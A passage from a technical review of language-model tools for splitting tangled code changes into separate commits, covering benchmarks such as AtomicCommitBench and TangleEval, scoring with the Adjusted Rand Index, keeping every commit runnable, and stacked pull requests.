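| 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 35 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 35 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 21 |

All three models did worst on commits with three or four purposes and improved again at five. This pattern is probably due more to the test than to the nature of real commits. With seven labels, there are 35 ways to choose either three or four but only 21 ways to choose five. A model that reports nearly every label will also be mostly right about a commit with five.

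Shortening the diffs had little effect. Koh and colleagues cut the input from 12,288 tokens (short pieces of text) to 1,024, keeping the file names and the beginning of each original commit's changes. The fine-tuned model's loss rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. A model can often recognize tests, documentation and build settings from file names alone, so it can identify several of the seven kinds without reading much code. It would need more of the diff to decide where each hunk belongs.

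Commit messages helped more. Removing them raised the fine-tuned model's loss from 0.10 to 0.15 and GPT-4.1's from 0.16 to 0.18. But these messages were unusually helpful, because each artificial commit included the messages of all the commits combined to make it, whereas a real message such as "Fix timeout" covers only one purpose out of three.

Opu, Wang and Chowdhury (2025), in *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets*, found a larger benefit from commit messages when they asked models whether a change to a Java method was part of a bug fix. Adding the message raised GPT-4o's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and missed fixes, from 0.73 to 0.88. This result also looks too optimistic. In 1,457 of the 1,764 test cases, the method was either the only one changed in a bug-fixing commit or had never been changed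 in one, so a message that mentioned a fix was almost enough to answer the question.

The detector also doesn't identify which hunks to separate. On the six-hunk patch, it might correctly report a fix, a test and a refactoring, but the programmer would still have to sort the hunks. If a commit contained two unrelated bug fixes, the correct output would be the single label "fix", so the programmer would get no warning.

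### Time and tokens

Splitting a commit with these tools takes about a minute and costs a few cents:

| | Time per commit | Tokens per commit | Price per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColaUntangle, DeepSeek-V3 | 72 seconds | Not reported | About $0.03 |
| Atomizer, DeepSeek-V3 | 55–69 seconds | 15,700–17,700 | $0.026–0.032 |
| Atomizer, GPT-4o | 48–63 seconds | 16,500–20,100 | $0.053–0.064 |

Hou and colleagues give ColaUntangle's cost as both $2.92 for 100 commits and $2.92 for one commit in the same sentence. The figure for 100 commits must be correct, because it agrees with Atomizer's cost on the same model. The discussion takes nearly half of ColaUntangle's time. Atomizer uses 72% of its tokens to infer the intent of each subgraph.

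Running time and token use rise steeply with patch size. Jiang and colleagues adapted Atomizer to Python and ran it on agents' patches, where it took about 26 minutes and generated 46,000 tokens per patch. Zhu and colleagues suggest using faster graph methods for simple commits and saving the language model for difficult ones, though a tool would first have to classify each commit. Detection takes much less computation, since Koh and colleagues' model processes the commit in a single pass. Including the commit message added only 0.04 seconds.

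### How the models go wrong

Hou and colleagues examined 50 of ColaUntangle's mistakes. It split changes too finely in 34 and too coarsely in 16. In 14 of the fine splits, it misidentified how edits were related. For example, it separated two logging edits with the same purpose because one recorded debugging details and the other a warning. In another 17 of the fine splits, the supposedly atomic original commit mixed several activities, so ColaUntangle's split may have been correct and the reference answer wrong.

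A model can give a wrong purpose that sounds convincing, especially if the commit message supports it. In a commit to PMD, a tool that checks Java code, the message described a bug fix, but the only change in one method was a variable renamed from `occurance` to `occ`. The model in Opu and colleagues' study classified this change as part of the fix. When they prompted it to explain its reasoning first, it correctly identified the rename. On its own, however, that instruction lowered GPT-4o's F1 score over all the changes from 0.88 to 0.85.

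Explanations don't solve this problem either. Four experienced developers rated ColaUntangle's explanations at 4.5 out of 5 on average, but Hou and colleagues did not report separate ratings for right and wrong splits. One split agreed exactly with the original commits but received the lowest rating for how well the reasoning matched a developer's. ColaUntangle had separated a bug fix, its tests and a version change, and one developer objected that the tests belonged with the fix.

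The amount of context also affects a model's accuracy. In *Beyond Summaries*, Weiss, Sosnovich and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 label hunks by type of change, such as a rename or a move. On average, 81% of its labels for a hunk were correct when it was given one file at a time, compared with 68% when given the whole patch and 64% when given each hunk alone. The test had 95 hunks, many of them invented. Hou and colleagues likewise found that ColaUntangle tended to be less accurate in projects whose commits had more changed statements. They suspect that the model loses track of earlier parts or splits too finely.

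A model that reads one file at a time can miss connections such as the one between h4 and h5, so Weiss and colleagues added a second step in which the model reads relevant hunks from the whole patch together. After labelling the hunks file by file, Gemini 3 found 92% of the links between renamed items and their uses, with no false links. Renames are easy to link, however, because the same name appears in both places.

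Unlike a graph tool with fixed rules, a language model can also split the same commit differently on different runs. Zhu and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee identical results. Hou and colleagues used the default settings. Neither group reports how often a second run split the same commit differently, so small differences between models, such as 69% against 71%, may be noise.

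The models may also have seen some of the original commits in training, because the test data come from public projects. To check this, Hou and colleagues made 300 new mixed commits from work that developers published after DeepSeek-V3's release. ColaUntangle scored 70% on the new C# commits and 66% on the Java ones, 2 and 3 points lower than on the original data. The plain prompt lost 3 and 4 points. Memorisation could explain these small drops, but not the large lead over graph tools.

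But the new commits were still artificial, and real mixtures can be much harder to separate. Lin and colleagues found that a simple tool that groups hunks by shared words did far better on artificial mixtures than on consecutive commits by the same developer, where the edits are more closely related.

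## Scoring a split that has no single right answer

Most researchers score a split by comparing it with the original commits that were combined to make an artificial mixed change. This treats the developers' split as the only correct one, although other splits may be just as good.

### Why artificial mixtures are easy

Suppose a researcher combines a timeout fix from March and a date formatting correction from October into one diff. The two commits probably change different files and use different names, so a tool can separate them without working out what either is for. In the six-hunk patch, one programmer made all the edits in one session, and the fix and the rename are in the same file.

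Koh and colleagues checked their artificial commits for this kind of overlap. Two of the purposes touched the same file in only a small fraction of the commits, although they shared a directory more often.

It is harder to say how much this inflates the scores. *An empirical evaluation of commit untangling tools* warns that tools may do worse on real commits, but results were mixed on the small expert-labelled set that Zhu and colleagues used. On C#, the share of statements placed correctly was about 7 percentage points lower on real commits than on artificial ones for the graph tools UTANGO and HD-GNN, but nearly 5 points higher for Atomizer. The real commits came from different projects than the artificial ones, which may also have affected the scores.

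### Counting pairs of hunks

Comparing splits fairly requires a score that works for any number of commits. The usual approach is to check whether each pair of hunks is in the same commit or in different ones. Six hunks, for example, make 15 pairs. The Rand index is the share of pairs that are in the same commit in both splits or in different commits in both.

This index gives too high a score to tools that put every hunk in its own commit. In the intended split of the six-hunk patch, {h1, h2, h3}, {h4, h5}, {h6}, 11 of the 15 pairs are in different commits. Such a tool gets all 11 right and scores 0.73 without analyzing how the hunks are related.

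The Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) corrects for this. Let A be the number of pairs that the reference puts together, B the number that the tool puts together, and S the number that both put together. With N pairs in total,

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), where E = A × B / N and M = (A + B) / 2.

E is the expected value of S after randomly shuffling the hunks while keeping the group sizes fixed. M is the value of S that would give a perfect score. Identical splits score 1, random splits average 0, and splits that do worse than chance score below 0.

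Suppose a tool puts h4 with the timeout fix, giving {h1, h2, h3, h4}, {h5}, {h6}. The reference has A = 4 pairs, three in the timeout commit and one in the rename. The tool has B = 6, all in its big commit, and S = 3 of them are correct. Then E = 4 × 6 / 15 = 1.6 and M = 5, so

ARI = (3 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6) = 0.41.

Other splits of the same patch score as follows:

| Split | Rand index | ARI |
|---|---|---|
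| The intended split | 1 | 1 |
| The test in its own commit | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| The constant h2 in the version commit | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| h4 with the timeout fix | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| The whole rename with the timeout fix | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| One commit per hunk | 0.73 | 0 |
| One commit for everything | 0.27 | 0 |
| One commit per file | 0.67 | −0.12 |

ARI correctly gives both lazy strategies 0, but it ranks the splits in the middle of the table in the wrong order. Putting the whole rename in the same commit as the fix scores 0.31, although this is defensible if the helper's misleading name hid the bug. Separating the two halves of the rename scores higher, at 0.41, even though it breaks the command-line program. ARI counts pairs and doesn't measure what each mistake does to the program. Jiang and colleagues add that such scores ignore order, so rearranging the same commits doesn't change the score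 even if one commit now needs code from a later one.

The choice of score and data can also make a crude method look excellent. *Evaluating Untangling Tools* (2023) used the plain Rand index on 809 real bug-fixing commits in Java, in which researchers had separated the fix from other changes by hand. Giving each file its own commit had the best median, 0.93, ahead of SmartCommit at 0.89 and Flexeme at 0.52. But half of the commits contained only the fix, and the scoring left out tests, comments and files in other languages. Many of the remaining changes were in one file, where grouping by file can't split anything by mistake. When the scoring left out only the tests, the scores fell to 0.75 for grouping by file and 0.73 for SmartCommit.

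Flexeme's result is less reliable because the researchers had to rebuild it for Java. Their version was 50% accurate on new artificial commits, compared with 81% for the original in C#.

### Real sequences of commits

Lin and colleagues built AtomicCommitBench, published in July 2026, from 800 real episodes in 10 established Python projects, where an episode is a run of consecutive commits by one author within 48 hours. They squashed each episode into a single diff and used the developer's original commits as the reference.

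They then measured how much easier artificial mixtures are to split. For each real episode with k commits, they combined k commits from k different episodes, then gave the same word-matching tool each diff and the correct number of commits. Its ARI was 0.33 higher on average for the artificial mixtures. This is the best evidence that the usual test is too easy, because the projects, the tool and the number of commits were the same. However, a word-matching tool probably benefits more than most from mixing unrelated topics, and Lin and colleagues don't report the same comparison for language models.

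In the main test, each coding agent received the squashed diff and could inspect the project and run analysis commands. The prompt included a note that hunks from the same file may belong to different commits, but it didn't give the number of commits to make. The agent had to return an ordered list of commits that used every hunk once.

Lin and colleagues scored these lists in three ways:

- **Replay:** whether the patches apply one after another.
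- **Agreement:** the ARI against the developer's commits.
- **Containment:** whether each test failure traces back to a single commit when someone removes one commit's edits at a time from the finished code.

Containment is easiest to see with a bad split. If the version commit contains the constant h2, removing either that commit or the timeout fix makes the timeout test fail, so the failure has two possible sources.

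Replay turned out to be easy. Apart from random grouping, every method scored at least 0.988 out of 1. A patch can apply cleanly and still leave a program that doesn't start, so this is a low bar. The other results varied much more:

| Method | ARI | ARI with dependency hints | Containment | Complete answers, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own commits | 1 | – | 0.922 | – |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.917 | 798 |
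| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.871 | 712 |
| One commit per file | 0.34 | – | – | – |
| MiniMax in Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.827 | 652 |
| Kimi in Claude Code | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.780 | 550 |

Two of the four agents did worse than grouping by file, which needs no model. File boundaries are a decent guide to purpose in these projects, even though they fail badly on the six-hunk patch. Grouping by connected dependencies scored poorly, which is consistent with the trouble older graph tools have when changes with different purposes are linked.

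The last column shows a more basic failure, leaving out hunks or using them twice, which Kimi did in 250 of its 800 answers. Lin and colleagues repaired such answers by adding the missing hunks to the last commit and deleting duplicates, so the scores are slightly too high. Discarding the faulty answers instead did not change the broad ranking.

The ranking is limited because each agent had one attempt at each episode, with one prompt, and GPT-5.4 ran in a different agent program from the other three. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 is small enough to be due to chance. Oddly, the averages for MiniMax and Kimi are at the very bottom of the 95% confidence intervals that Lin and colleagues give for them, 0.31–0.37 and 0.28–0.35. The two stronger agents still clearly scored higher than the two weaker ones.

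Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the scores. The projects are public, so the models may have seen some of the commits in training, but all four scored higher on episodes from after their training data ended, with GPT-5.4's average rising by 0.16.

### Hard episodes and common mistakes

Lin and colleagues ranked the episodes by difficulty, based on number of commits and diff size. GPT-5.4 held up well on the hard ones, scoring 0.41. Kimi fell to 0.12, while the score for grouping by file stayed fairly steady. Someone with a large patch and a weak model would therefore be better off grouping by file.

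They also found two recurring mistakes in the agents' logs. Agents often put unrelated hunks in one commit because the hunks were in the same file. They also put tests and helper edits with the nearest change in the text instead of the change they supported. One episode, much like the six-hunk patch, mixed a timeout fix, a refactoring of the command-line option parsing, and some release information. Grouping by file put the fix with part of the refactoring and separated it from related edits in other files. An agent that relies on closeness can make the same mistake.

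Choosing the wrong number of commits explains only some of the errors. Agents often made the right number of commits, or close to it, but put hunks in the wrong ones.

Lin and colleagues gave the agents hints from two programs. One listed dependencies between hunks, and the other identified similar hunks and flagged neighbouring hunks that seemed to have different roles, such as a change in behaviour next to a cleanup. The hints raised MiniMax's ARI by 0.075 and Kimi's by 0.049, but made no measurable difference to GPT-5.4 or GLM-5. The stronger agents may already find this information, since they can read the code and run their own analysis. Lin and colleagues always supplied both kinds of hint together, so the results don't show which one helped.

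### What 0.46 means

Splits with similar ARI scores can differ in how useful they are to a reviewer. Suppose a patch has 24 hunks, the median in one of the sets of agent patches that Jiang and colleagues collected, and three purposes with eight hunks each. A tool that puts five hunks in the wrong commit can score 0.46, even though the other 19 are in the right place. A tool that cleanly divides each purpose into two commits of four hunks scores 0.51, and one that merges two purposes and separates the third scores 0.55. A reviewer might be quite happy with the finer split but would have to repair the one with five stray hunks.

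The average score can't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. Some of the lost points probably reflect taste, but others certainly reflect mistakes, since agents often misplaced hunks even when they made about the right number of commits.

The developers' commits are an imperfect reference too. Maintainers accepted them, but nobody checked that each one had a single purpose. Lin and colleagues found that 2.3% of the squashed hunks contained edits from more than one original commit, so no way of sorting whole hunks could reproduce those commits exactly. On the 356 episodes without this problem, the agents ranked in the same order as on the full set.

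Most importantly, the benchmark has no score for a second developer who splits the same patches, and anyone who uses it to decide whether to trust an agent needs one. Herbold and colleagues found that four people often couldn't agree on whether a line was part of a bug fix, so a second developer would surely score below 1. An agent that scores 0.46 would be far from good enough if that developer scored 0.9, but nearly as good as a colleague if the developer scored 0.55.

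The next best thing is to compare the agents with each other:

| | Developers | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | MiniMax | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | – | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5 | 0.43 | 0.59 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MiniMax | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 |
| Kimi | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.44 | – |

GLM-5, MiniMax and Kimi each agreed more with every other agent than with the developers. GPT-5.4 agreed most with GLM-5, and agreed with MiniMax and Kimi about as much as with the developers.

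One explanation is that the agents share bad habits, such as relying too much on files, and so agree on the same wrong answers. Another is that the developers' commits partly record how the work happened to go. Someone who forgets an edit and commits it an hour later creates a boundary that nobody could infer from the finished diff. Both explanations are probably partly true, so agreement between agents is weak evidence that a split is good.

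The containment scores are more encouraging. GPT-5.4 scored 0.917, almost the same as the developers' 0.922, despite the large disagreement about grouping. By this measure, most of the disagreements did little harm. However, Lin and colleagues could calculate containment for only 151 episodes, where the developer had changed tests that still ran and gave a usable result. An agent can also raise its score by splitting less, because a single commit for everything would contain all failures. Containment also doesn't reflect whether comments and documentation are in the right commit, because misplacing them doesn't make tests fail.

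### Letting a model choose the better history

If there is no single right answer, a judge could compare two histories and pick the better one. *GitGoodBench* (Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov, 2025), a benchmark of three Git tasks, takes this approach. Its splitting task uses runs of up to six commits that changed the same file, taken from Python, Java and Kotlin projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars. The agent receives the combined hunks and has to turn them into a series of commits.

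A language model then compared the agent's commits with the developer's on their messages, their size, whether the edits in each commit belonged together, and whether the commits followed a logical order. Because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. They counted a task as solved only if the judge chose the agent's version both times.

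GPT-4o solved 14 of the 60 splitting tasks (23%). To solve a task, the agent had to beat the developer in both rounds of judging. If the two histories were always equally good and the judge chose at random, the agent would do this a quarter of the time. GPT-4o may therefore be about as good as the developers, or clearly worse in most cases. The number of times the developer won both rounds would show which is true, but Lindenbauer and colleagues report only the agent's wins.

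The paper argues that the judge is consistent because GPT-4o scored a similar 27% on the related task of tidying existing commits. This argument is weak because a biased judge could also give similar scores on two similar tasks. The paper acknowledges the risk of bias and recommends using several models as judges. The verdicts also mix the quality of the split with the quality of the commit messages, so an agent could win by writing good descriptions of badly grouped edits.

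The task is also narrower than real untangling. The agent can sort only the hunks in one file, and the benchmark puts all other edits in a final commit. If the chosen file were `client.py` in the six-hunk patch, the agent could separate h1 from h4, but h2, h3, h5 and h6 would all go in the final commit.

GPT-4o also needed special tools to get this far, which let it choose hunks directly. In an ordinary terminal, it made no meaningful progress, partly because commands such as `git add -p` stop and wait for an answer. AtomicCommitBench avoids this difficulty because the agents only return a list.

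### Scoring without a reference

A patch that an agent wrote in one go has no original commits to compare with. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked at when the tests begin to pass. They took the tests that fail before the patch and pass after it, and assigned each to the commit after which it passes for good. If qᵢ is the share of these tests assigned to commit i, and there are k commits, then

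evenness = −(1 / log k) × the sum of qᵢ log qᵢ,

leaving out commits with no such tests. The result is 0 if all the tests start passing at the same commit and 1 if every commit has an equal share. The idea is that a good split delivers a patch's new behaviour in stages.

When RucTangle, the researchers' own tool, split 131 agent patches, the commit with the most newly passing tests in each patch had an average of 55% of that patch's total. With four other methods, the average was 61–74%. Making one commit per hunk gave 61%, even though it produced more than three times as many commits as RucTangle. Splitting a patch into smaller pieces therefore doesn't necessarily spread its behaviour more evenly.

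The measure suits patches with several features, but not mixtures of a fix and a refactoring. The six-hunk patch has one new test, which starts to pass with the timeout fix. Renaming a function or changing the version number shouldn't make any failing test pass, so the intended split would have an evenness of 0, the same as a single commit.

### Scores for newer models

Nobody seems to have published AtomicCommitBench scores for the successors to GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Stronger models did better, especially on hard episodes, so the best current ones would probably score above 0.46. Without a score for a second developer, it would be hard to say how much of any improvement mattered.

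Jiang and colleagues split agents' patches with another recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but those patches have no reference split, so there is no ARI to compare. They used GPT-6-Luna only to repair bugs. In *Introducing GitBench*, GitKraken, which sells Git software, describes testing 43 models on 204 small Git tasks. These tasks are artificial and much simpler than a real patch. In *Multiple separate feature development commits*, for example, the model has to combine unfinished commits into one group per feature. Each commit adds a line such as `feat1a` to a text file with a name like `feature1.txt` or `feature2.txt`, so a model could group the commits correctly by reading the file names.

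## Keeping the program runnable after every commit

A commit history can closely match the developer's grouping of the changes and still contain versions of the program that crash. Anyone who stops at one of those versions, to look for a bug or to merge only some of the commits, has a broken program.

### Patches that apply and programs that break

Git applies a hunk if it finds the hunk's context, the few unchanged lines around it, in the file. Suppose someone splits the six-hunk patch into {h1, h2, h3}, {h4}, {h5} and {h6}. All four commits apply cleanly, but after h4 `cli.py` still refers to the old name, `do_reply`, which no longer exists. Committing h5 first doesn't help, because `cli.py` would then refer to the new name, `check_reply`, before it exists.

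The timeout constant is less of a problem. The fix in h1 needs h2, but h2 doesn't need h1, so h2 can go in its own commit if that commit comes first. Putting commits in the right order is enough when the dependency runs one way, but edits that need each other have to stay together. For a rename with hundreds of callers, a programmer can also keep the old name as an alias for a few commits, move the callers over in batches, and then delete the alias. An untangling tool can't add an alias, because it may only use edits already in the patch.

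Dependencies between whole commits can be harder to see. *Semantic Slicing of Software Version Histories*, by Li, Rubin and Chechik, gives an example with five small Java commits. The newest adds a method that should return −1, and a developer wants to copy it to an older release. The method calls a function that an earlier commit corrected, and without that correction the method returns 1. It also reads a field that another commit declared, so it won't compile without that commit. One of the patch's context lines is a comment from yet another commit, and Git reports a conflict if the comment is missing, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Git checks only the text, so it doesn't detect that the correction or the field declaration is missing.

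### Who uses the versions in between

The Linux kernel documentation asks for every patch in a series to leave a kernel that builds and runs. The main reason is `git bisect`, which can stop at any point in a series. The documentation says developers who use it ["will not thank you if you introduce bugs in the middle"]().

A broken version can send an automatic bisection to the wrong commit. The test script reports its result as an exit code. According to Git's manual, 0 means the version is good, 125 means the script can't test it, and any other number up to 127 means it is bad. A Python program that crashes normally returns 1, so a version that crashes because of a half-finished rename counts as bad unless the script's author has allowed for this. The search can then end at the rename even though the real fault came later.

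Skipping the broken version is better, but broken versions are often consecutive, because the program may stay broken for many commits. According to Couder's article in Git's documentation, the skip command used to move to the next-best commit, which was often in the same broken stretch. After two kernel developers complained, Git began choosing the next commit partly at random. If the fault is inside the broken stretch, Couder suggests squashing the commit that broke the program with the one that fixed it, replaying the commits in between on top, and searching the new history. This works, but it's a lot to do while looking for a bug.

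The person searching for the commit that introduced a bug may not be a developer. The Linux kernel documentation's *How to verify bugs and bisect regressions* tells people who report bugs to build, install and boot a kernel at each step, and to skip any version that fails for unrelated reasons. With each broken version, they go through a build and perhaps a reboot but learn nothing about the bug.

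If a team puts each piece in its own pull request, continuous integration runs the automatic tests on each one. This helps the team notice earlier when a piece stops the program from running, and a project is likely to reject such a piece.

Partial merging carries a similar risk. *Recovering Commit Dependencies for Selective Code Integration in Software Product Lines*, which uses data from a family of mobile applications, points out that the developer who integrates a change usually didn't write it. If h2 were in the version commit, that developer could easily copy the timeout fix to another product without its constant.

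Carefully split commits can still break the program when they are merged with other work. Suppose a colleague adds a call to `do_reply` on another branch while the rename is under review. Both branches work, and they merge without a conflict because they change different lines. But the merged program is broken, because the added call uses the old name. A team therefore has to check the program again after a merge or a rebase.

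It is hard to know how often people's commit histories break the kernel's rule. In *There and Back Again*, Tufano, Palomba and colleagues tried to compile 219,395 versions of 100 Java projects, and on average only 38% of a project's history compiled. Most failures occurred because the build tool couldn't resolve outside libraries that the old versions needed, and recent versions were far more likely to compile than early ones. The 38% mostly reflects the age of the code, so it doesn't measure how carefully developers split their commits.

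### How much to check

Running every test after every commit would be the safest policy, but it is expensive. With N configurations, T tests and M commits, it takes N × T × M test runs. Couder recommends running the full suite only at a few points and using bisection when something fails, which takes roughly

c × N × T + b × M × log₂ M

test runs, where c is the number of full rounds and b is the number of bugs per commit. For 200 commits, 1,000 tests, one configuration, two full rounds and one bug in every 20 commits, that is about 2,080 runs instead of 200,000. The saving depends on being able to run the versions in between, so a quick check that each one starts is worth having even if the full suite runs rarely.

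A strict policy can also make commits larger. Wloka, Ryder and colleagues (2008) warn in *Safe-Commit Analysis to Facilitate Team Software Development* that programmers who are allowed to commit only when all tests pass may go a long time between commits, which makes duplicated work and merge conflicts more likely. Their analysis looks for edits in unfinished work that a programmer can commit early without causing more tests to fail.

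Several other tools predict which edits need each other. Crisp builds versions of a Java program that contain only some of a programmer's edits but still compile, to help find the edit that made a test fail. According to Jiang and colleagues, SmartCommit, the graph tool by Shen and colleagues, avoids groupings that would cause compilation errors and puts each commit after those it depends on.

Li, Rubin and Chechik's tool, CSlicer, selects the commits that a feature needs. It runs the feature's tests once and records which methods they use, then adds everything those methods refer to. It keeps the commits that produced this code, along with any that supply missing context lines. Testing every subset of commits would be impractical because 20 commits have about a million subsets, which would take two years to test at one minute each.

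Predicting whether a commit will run is harder in Python, which has no compilation step to catch a missing name. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which two edits are linked only by a value. One edit replaces the entry `local` with `sqlite` in a list of storage backends, and the other changes the default backend from `local` to `sqlite`. A startup file looks up the default in the list, so it crashes if either edit is present without the other. A tool could find that the startup file uses both the list and the default, but it would have to work out their values to determine that the edits belong in one commit.

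### Running the code after each commit

Jiang and colleagues' tool, RucTangle, published in October 2026, loads each version to see whether it works. It counts a version as runnable if pytest, a testing program for Python, can find and load its tests. The tests don't have to pass, because the original patch may contain a bug and untangling isn't supposed to change the final code. The procedure has five steps:

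1. A program divides the patch into edits, and an agent reads them along with the project's code. The agent proposes an ordered list of commits, each with a message. It can split an edit that serves several purposes, such as a new file containing two features.
2. RucTangle checks that the plan uses every edit exactly once, and sends it back to the agent if it doesn't. It then applies the commits in order and loads the tests after each one.
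3. If a version fails to load, RucTangle tries a different order. If the error is about a missing module, for example, it may help to move the commit that adds the module forward.
4. If a version still fails, a new agent session receives the plan and the error, and can regroup, reorder or split the edits. RucTangle allows up to two of these sessions.
5. As a last resort, RucTangle merges the failing commit with the next one, and with later ones if necessary, until the result loads.

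Suppose `cli.py` begins with `from client import do_reply`, and the agent proposes {h1, h2, h3}, {h4}, {h5}, {h6}. The program loads after the timeout fix. After h4, Python can't find `do_reply`, so any test that imports `cli.py` fails to load. Reordering the commits can't fix this, but an agent that reads the error will probably put h4 and h5 together. If it doesn't, step 5 merges them. Merging would cause a problem if the final plan had put h6 between h4 and h5, because the version number change would end up in the rename commit.

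Step 5 always succeeds eventually, since in the worst case it leaves one commit containing the whole patch. RucTangle can therefore guarantee a runnable history for any patch whose final code loads. The number of commits left is the more interesting result.

### Results on agents' patches

Jiang and colleagues compared five methods on 131 patches that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for SWE-CI, a benchmark of multi-round development. Armchr is an open-source tool that combines dependency analysis with a language model, and Atomizer groups edits by intent. Armchr, Atomizer and RucTangle all used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

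| Method | Average number of commits | Histories that load after every commit | Tests that fail temporarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| One commit per hunk | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 6.5 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | 7.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

RucTangle produced a median of eight commits, and only one of its 131 histories was a single commit, so it evidently didn't reach 100% by merging everything. The other methods failed often even though their commits were in dependency order, which suggests that analysing dependencies isn't enough. If the table included the five patches that Armchr and Atomizer each failed to reproduce, the share of their histories that load after every commit would drop slightly, to 76% and 71%.

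The comparison is still a little unfair, because any of these methods could reach 100% by adding RucTangle's merging step. They would then produce fewer commits, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test how many fewer.

The last column gives the average share of tests that pass in the final version but go from passing to failing at an earlier commit. RucTangle did well on this measure without using test results to choose its commits. Part of its advantage probably comes from the loading check, since when a test file can't load, all its tests fail.

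RucTangle took 4.6 minutes per patch on average, about three quarters of Armchr's time and less than a fifth of Atomizer's.

However, loading the tests is a weak check. Whether it catches the half-finished rename depends on how `cli.py` refers to the helper:

```python
from client import do_reply    # fails when Python loads the file

import client
def show(reply):
    client.do_reply(reply)     # fails only when something calls show()
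```

Python doesn't look up a name used inside a function until the function runs, so RucTangle could accept a history in which h1 comes before h2, even though the program would fail as soon as it tried to connect. The kernel's stricter rule requires each version to run properly. A team with a fast test suite could also run it after each commit.

### Whether split histories help the next agent

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether an agent fixes bugs more often when it can read a split history. Their evaluation, TangleEval, used 453 SWE-CI patches that were written by six models and broke tests that used to pass. The agent that wrote each patch later got some of the broken tests to pass again, which is evidence that the faults were repairable.

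A different agent then received the broken code and had 80 steps to repair it. An attempt succeeded only if all the broken tests passed and no previously passing test failed. The agent worked either without a split history or with one from Armchr, Atomizer or RucTangle. With RucTangle's history, it also received the result of `git bisect`, which identified the commit that probably caused the fault. All the projects were in Python, and no human reviewers took part.

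The two main models, both small enough to run on a few graphics cards, made three attempts per patch. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

| | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| No split history | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| Armchr's history | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Atomizer's history | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| RucTangle's history and bisect result | 31.3% | 36.0% |

RucTangle's condition produced roughly one extra success in every 20 attempts. The history helped in one case where an agent had deleted code that added line breaks to a program's help text, which made eight tests fail. Without the history, Nemotron removed two calls that trim whitespace, which fixed nothing. With it, Nemotron looked at the suspected commit and restored the deleted code. In another attempt, it suspected one of the trimming calls but left it alone after finding the same call in an earlier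 version. All three attempts with the history succeeded, and none of the three without it did. A history can also hurt. A misleading commit message about the same deletion led Qwen to use up its steps without changing anything.

Four more models each tried 150 of the patches once with RucTangle's history and bisect result and once without. With this information, MiMo-V2.6-Flash rose from 44 successes to 54 and Qwen3.7-Flash from 75 to 80, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 92 and GPT-6-Luna fell from 75 to 73. Apart from MiMo's, these differences are small enough that a second run could easily reverse them.

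All six models fixed the original faults more often with the history, but five also broke other tests more often. GPT-6-Luna fixed all the target tests in 79.3% of attempts, up from 70.7%, but caused new failures in 43.3%, up from 34.0%. One possible reason for the new failures is that an agent that knows which commit caused the fault may undo the whole commit, including the change it was meant to make. A team that gives its agents the history should run the full test suite on their repairs.

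The model in the experiment that did best without a history gained nothing from having one. In *HAFixAgent*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with projects' ordinary, unsplit histories. They told a repair agent where the bug was and gave it information from the commit that last changed those lines. On 854 Java bugs and 501 Python bugs, the best way of supplying this information increased repairs by 4.4% and 1.1% respectively with the strongest of three models, and by up to 64.3% with the weaker ones.

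Shi and colleagues also report that three ways of supplying history together repaired 684 of the Java bugs, compared with 522 without history. Some of that gain may come from making three attempts instead of one. In TangleEval, two extra attempts raised Qwen's success from 26.9% to 40.4% without any split history.

### What caused the improvement

TangleEval can't separate the effect of the split from the effect of the bisect result, because only RucTangle's condition included a bisect result. RucTangle's histories raised success by 4.4 and 5.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 1.9 for those from Armchr and Atomizer, and the bisect result may account for most of the difference. That would still be a benefit of runnable commits, since bisection needs versions that run. But most of Armchr's histories loaded after every commit in the earlier test, so Jiang and colleagues could have tried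 bisection on those too.

It's also unclear whether the agents without a split history could see the original patch as one large commit. If they couldn't, some of the improvement may come from seeing the changes at all rather than from the split. In the help-text case, a diff of the whole patch would also have contained the deleted lines, though the agent would have had more to search through.

To test the effect of coarser histories, Jiang and colleagues took the same 150 patches, each with at least four commits, and randomly merged neighbouring commits until half as many were left. They then ran the bisection again. Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%, or from about 157 to 143 of 450 attempts. The result favours smaller commits, but only slightly. Merging also combined changes with different purposes and made the commit identified by bisection larger, so the agent had less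 precise information about the fault. A more direct test would give agents the same RucTangle history with and without the bisect result.

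## Stacked changes and what they cost

If a program still runs after each commit, a team can review and merge the commits one at a time. When each commit depends on the one before, programmers can arrange them as a stack, an ordered chain of pull requests. Stacking lets them keep working while they wait for reviews, but a correction near the bottom can require more work on every pull request above it.

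### Three commits as three reviews

In its simplest version, the six-hunk patch doesn't need a stack. The timeout fix, the rename and the version number work in any order, so the programmer could open a separate pull request against the main branch for each. In the harder version, the fix calls the renamed helper and can't go in before the rename. The version number should come last, because the new release is supposed to include both changes. The programmer therefore starts each branch from the one before:

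```
main
 └── rename-helper          pull request 1: h4, h5
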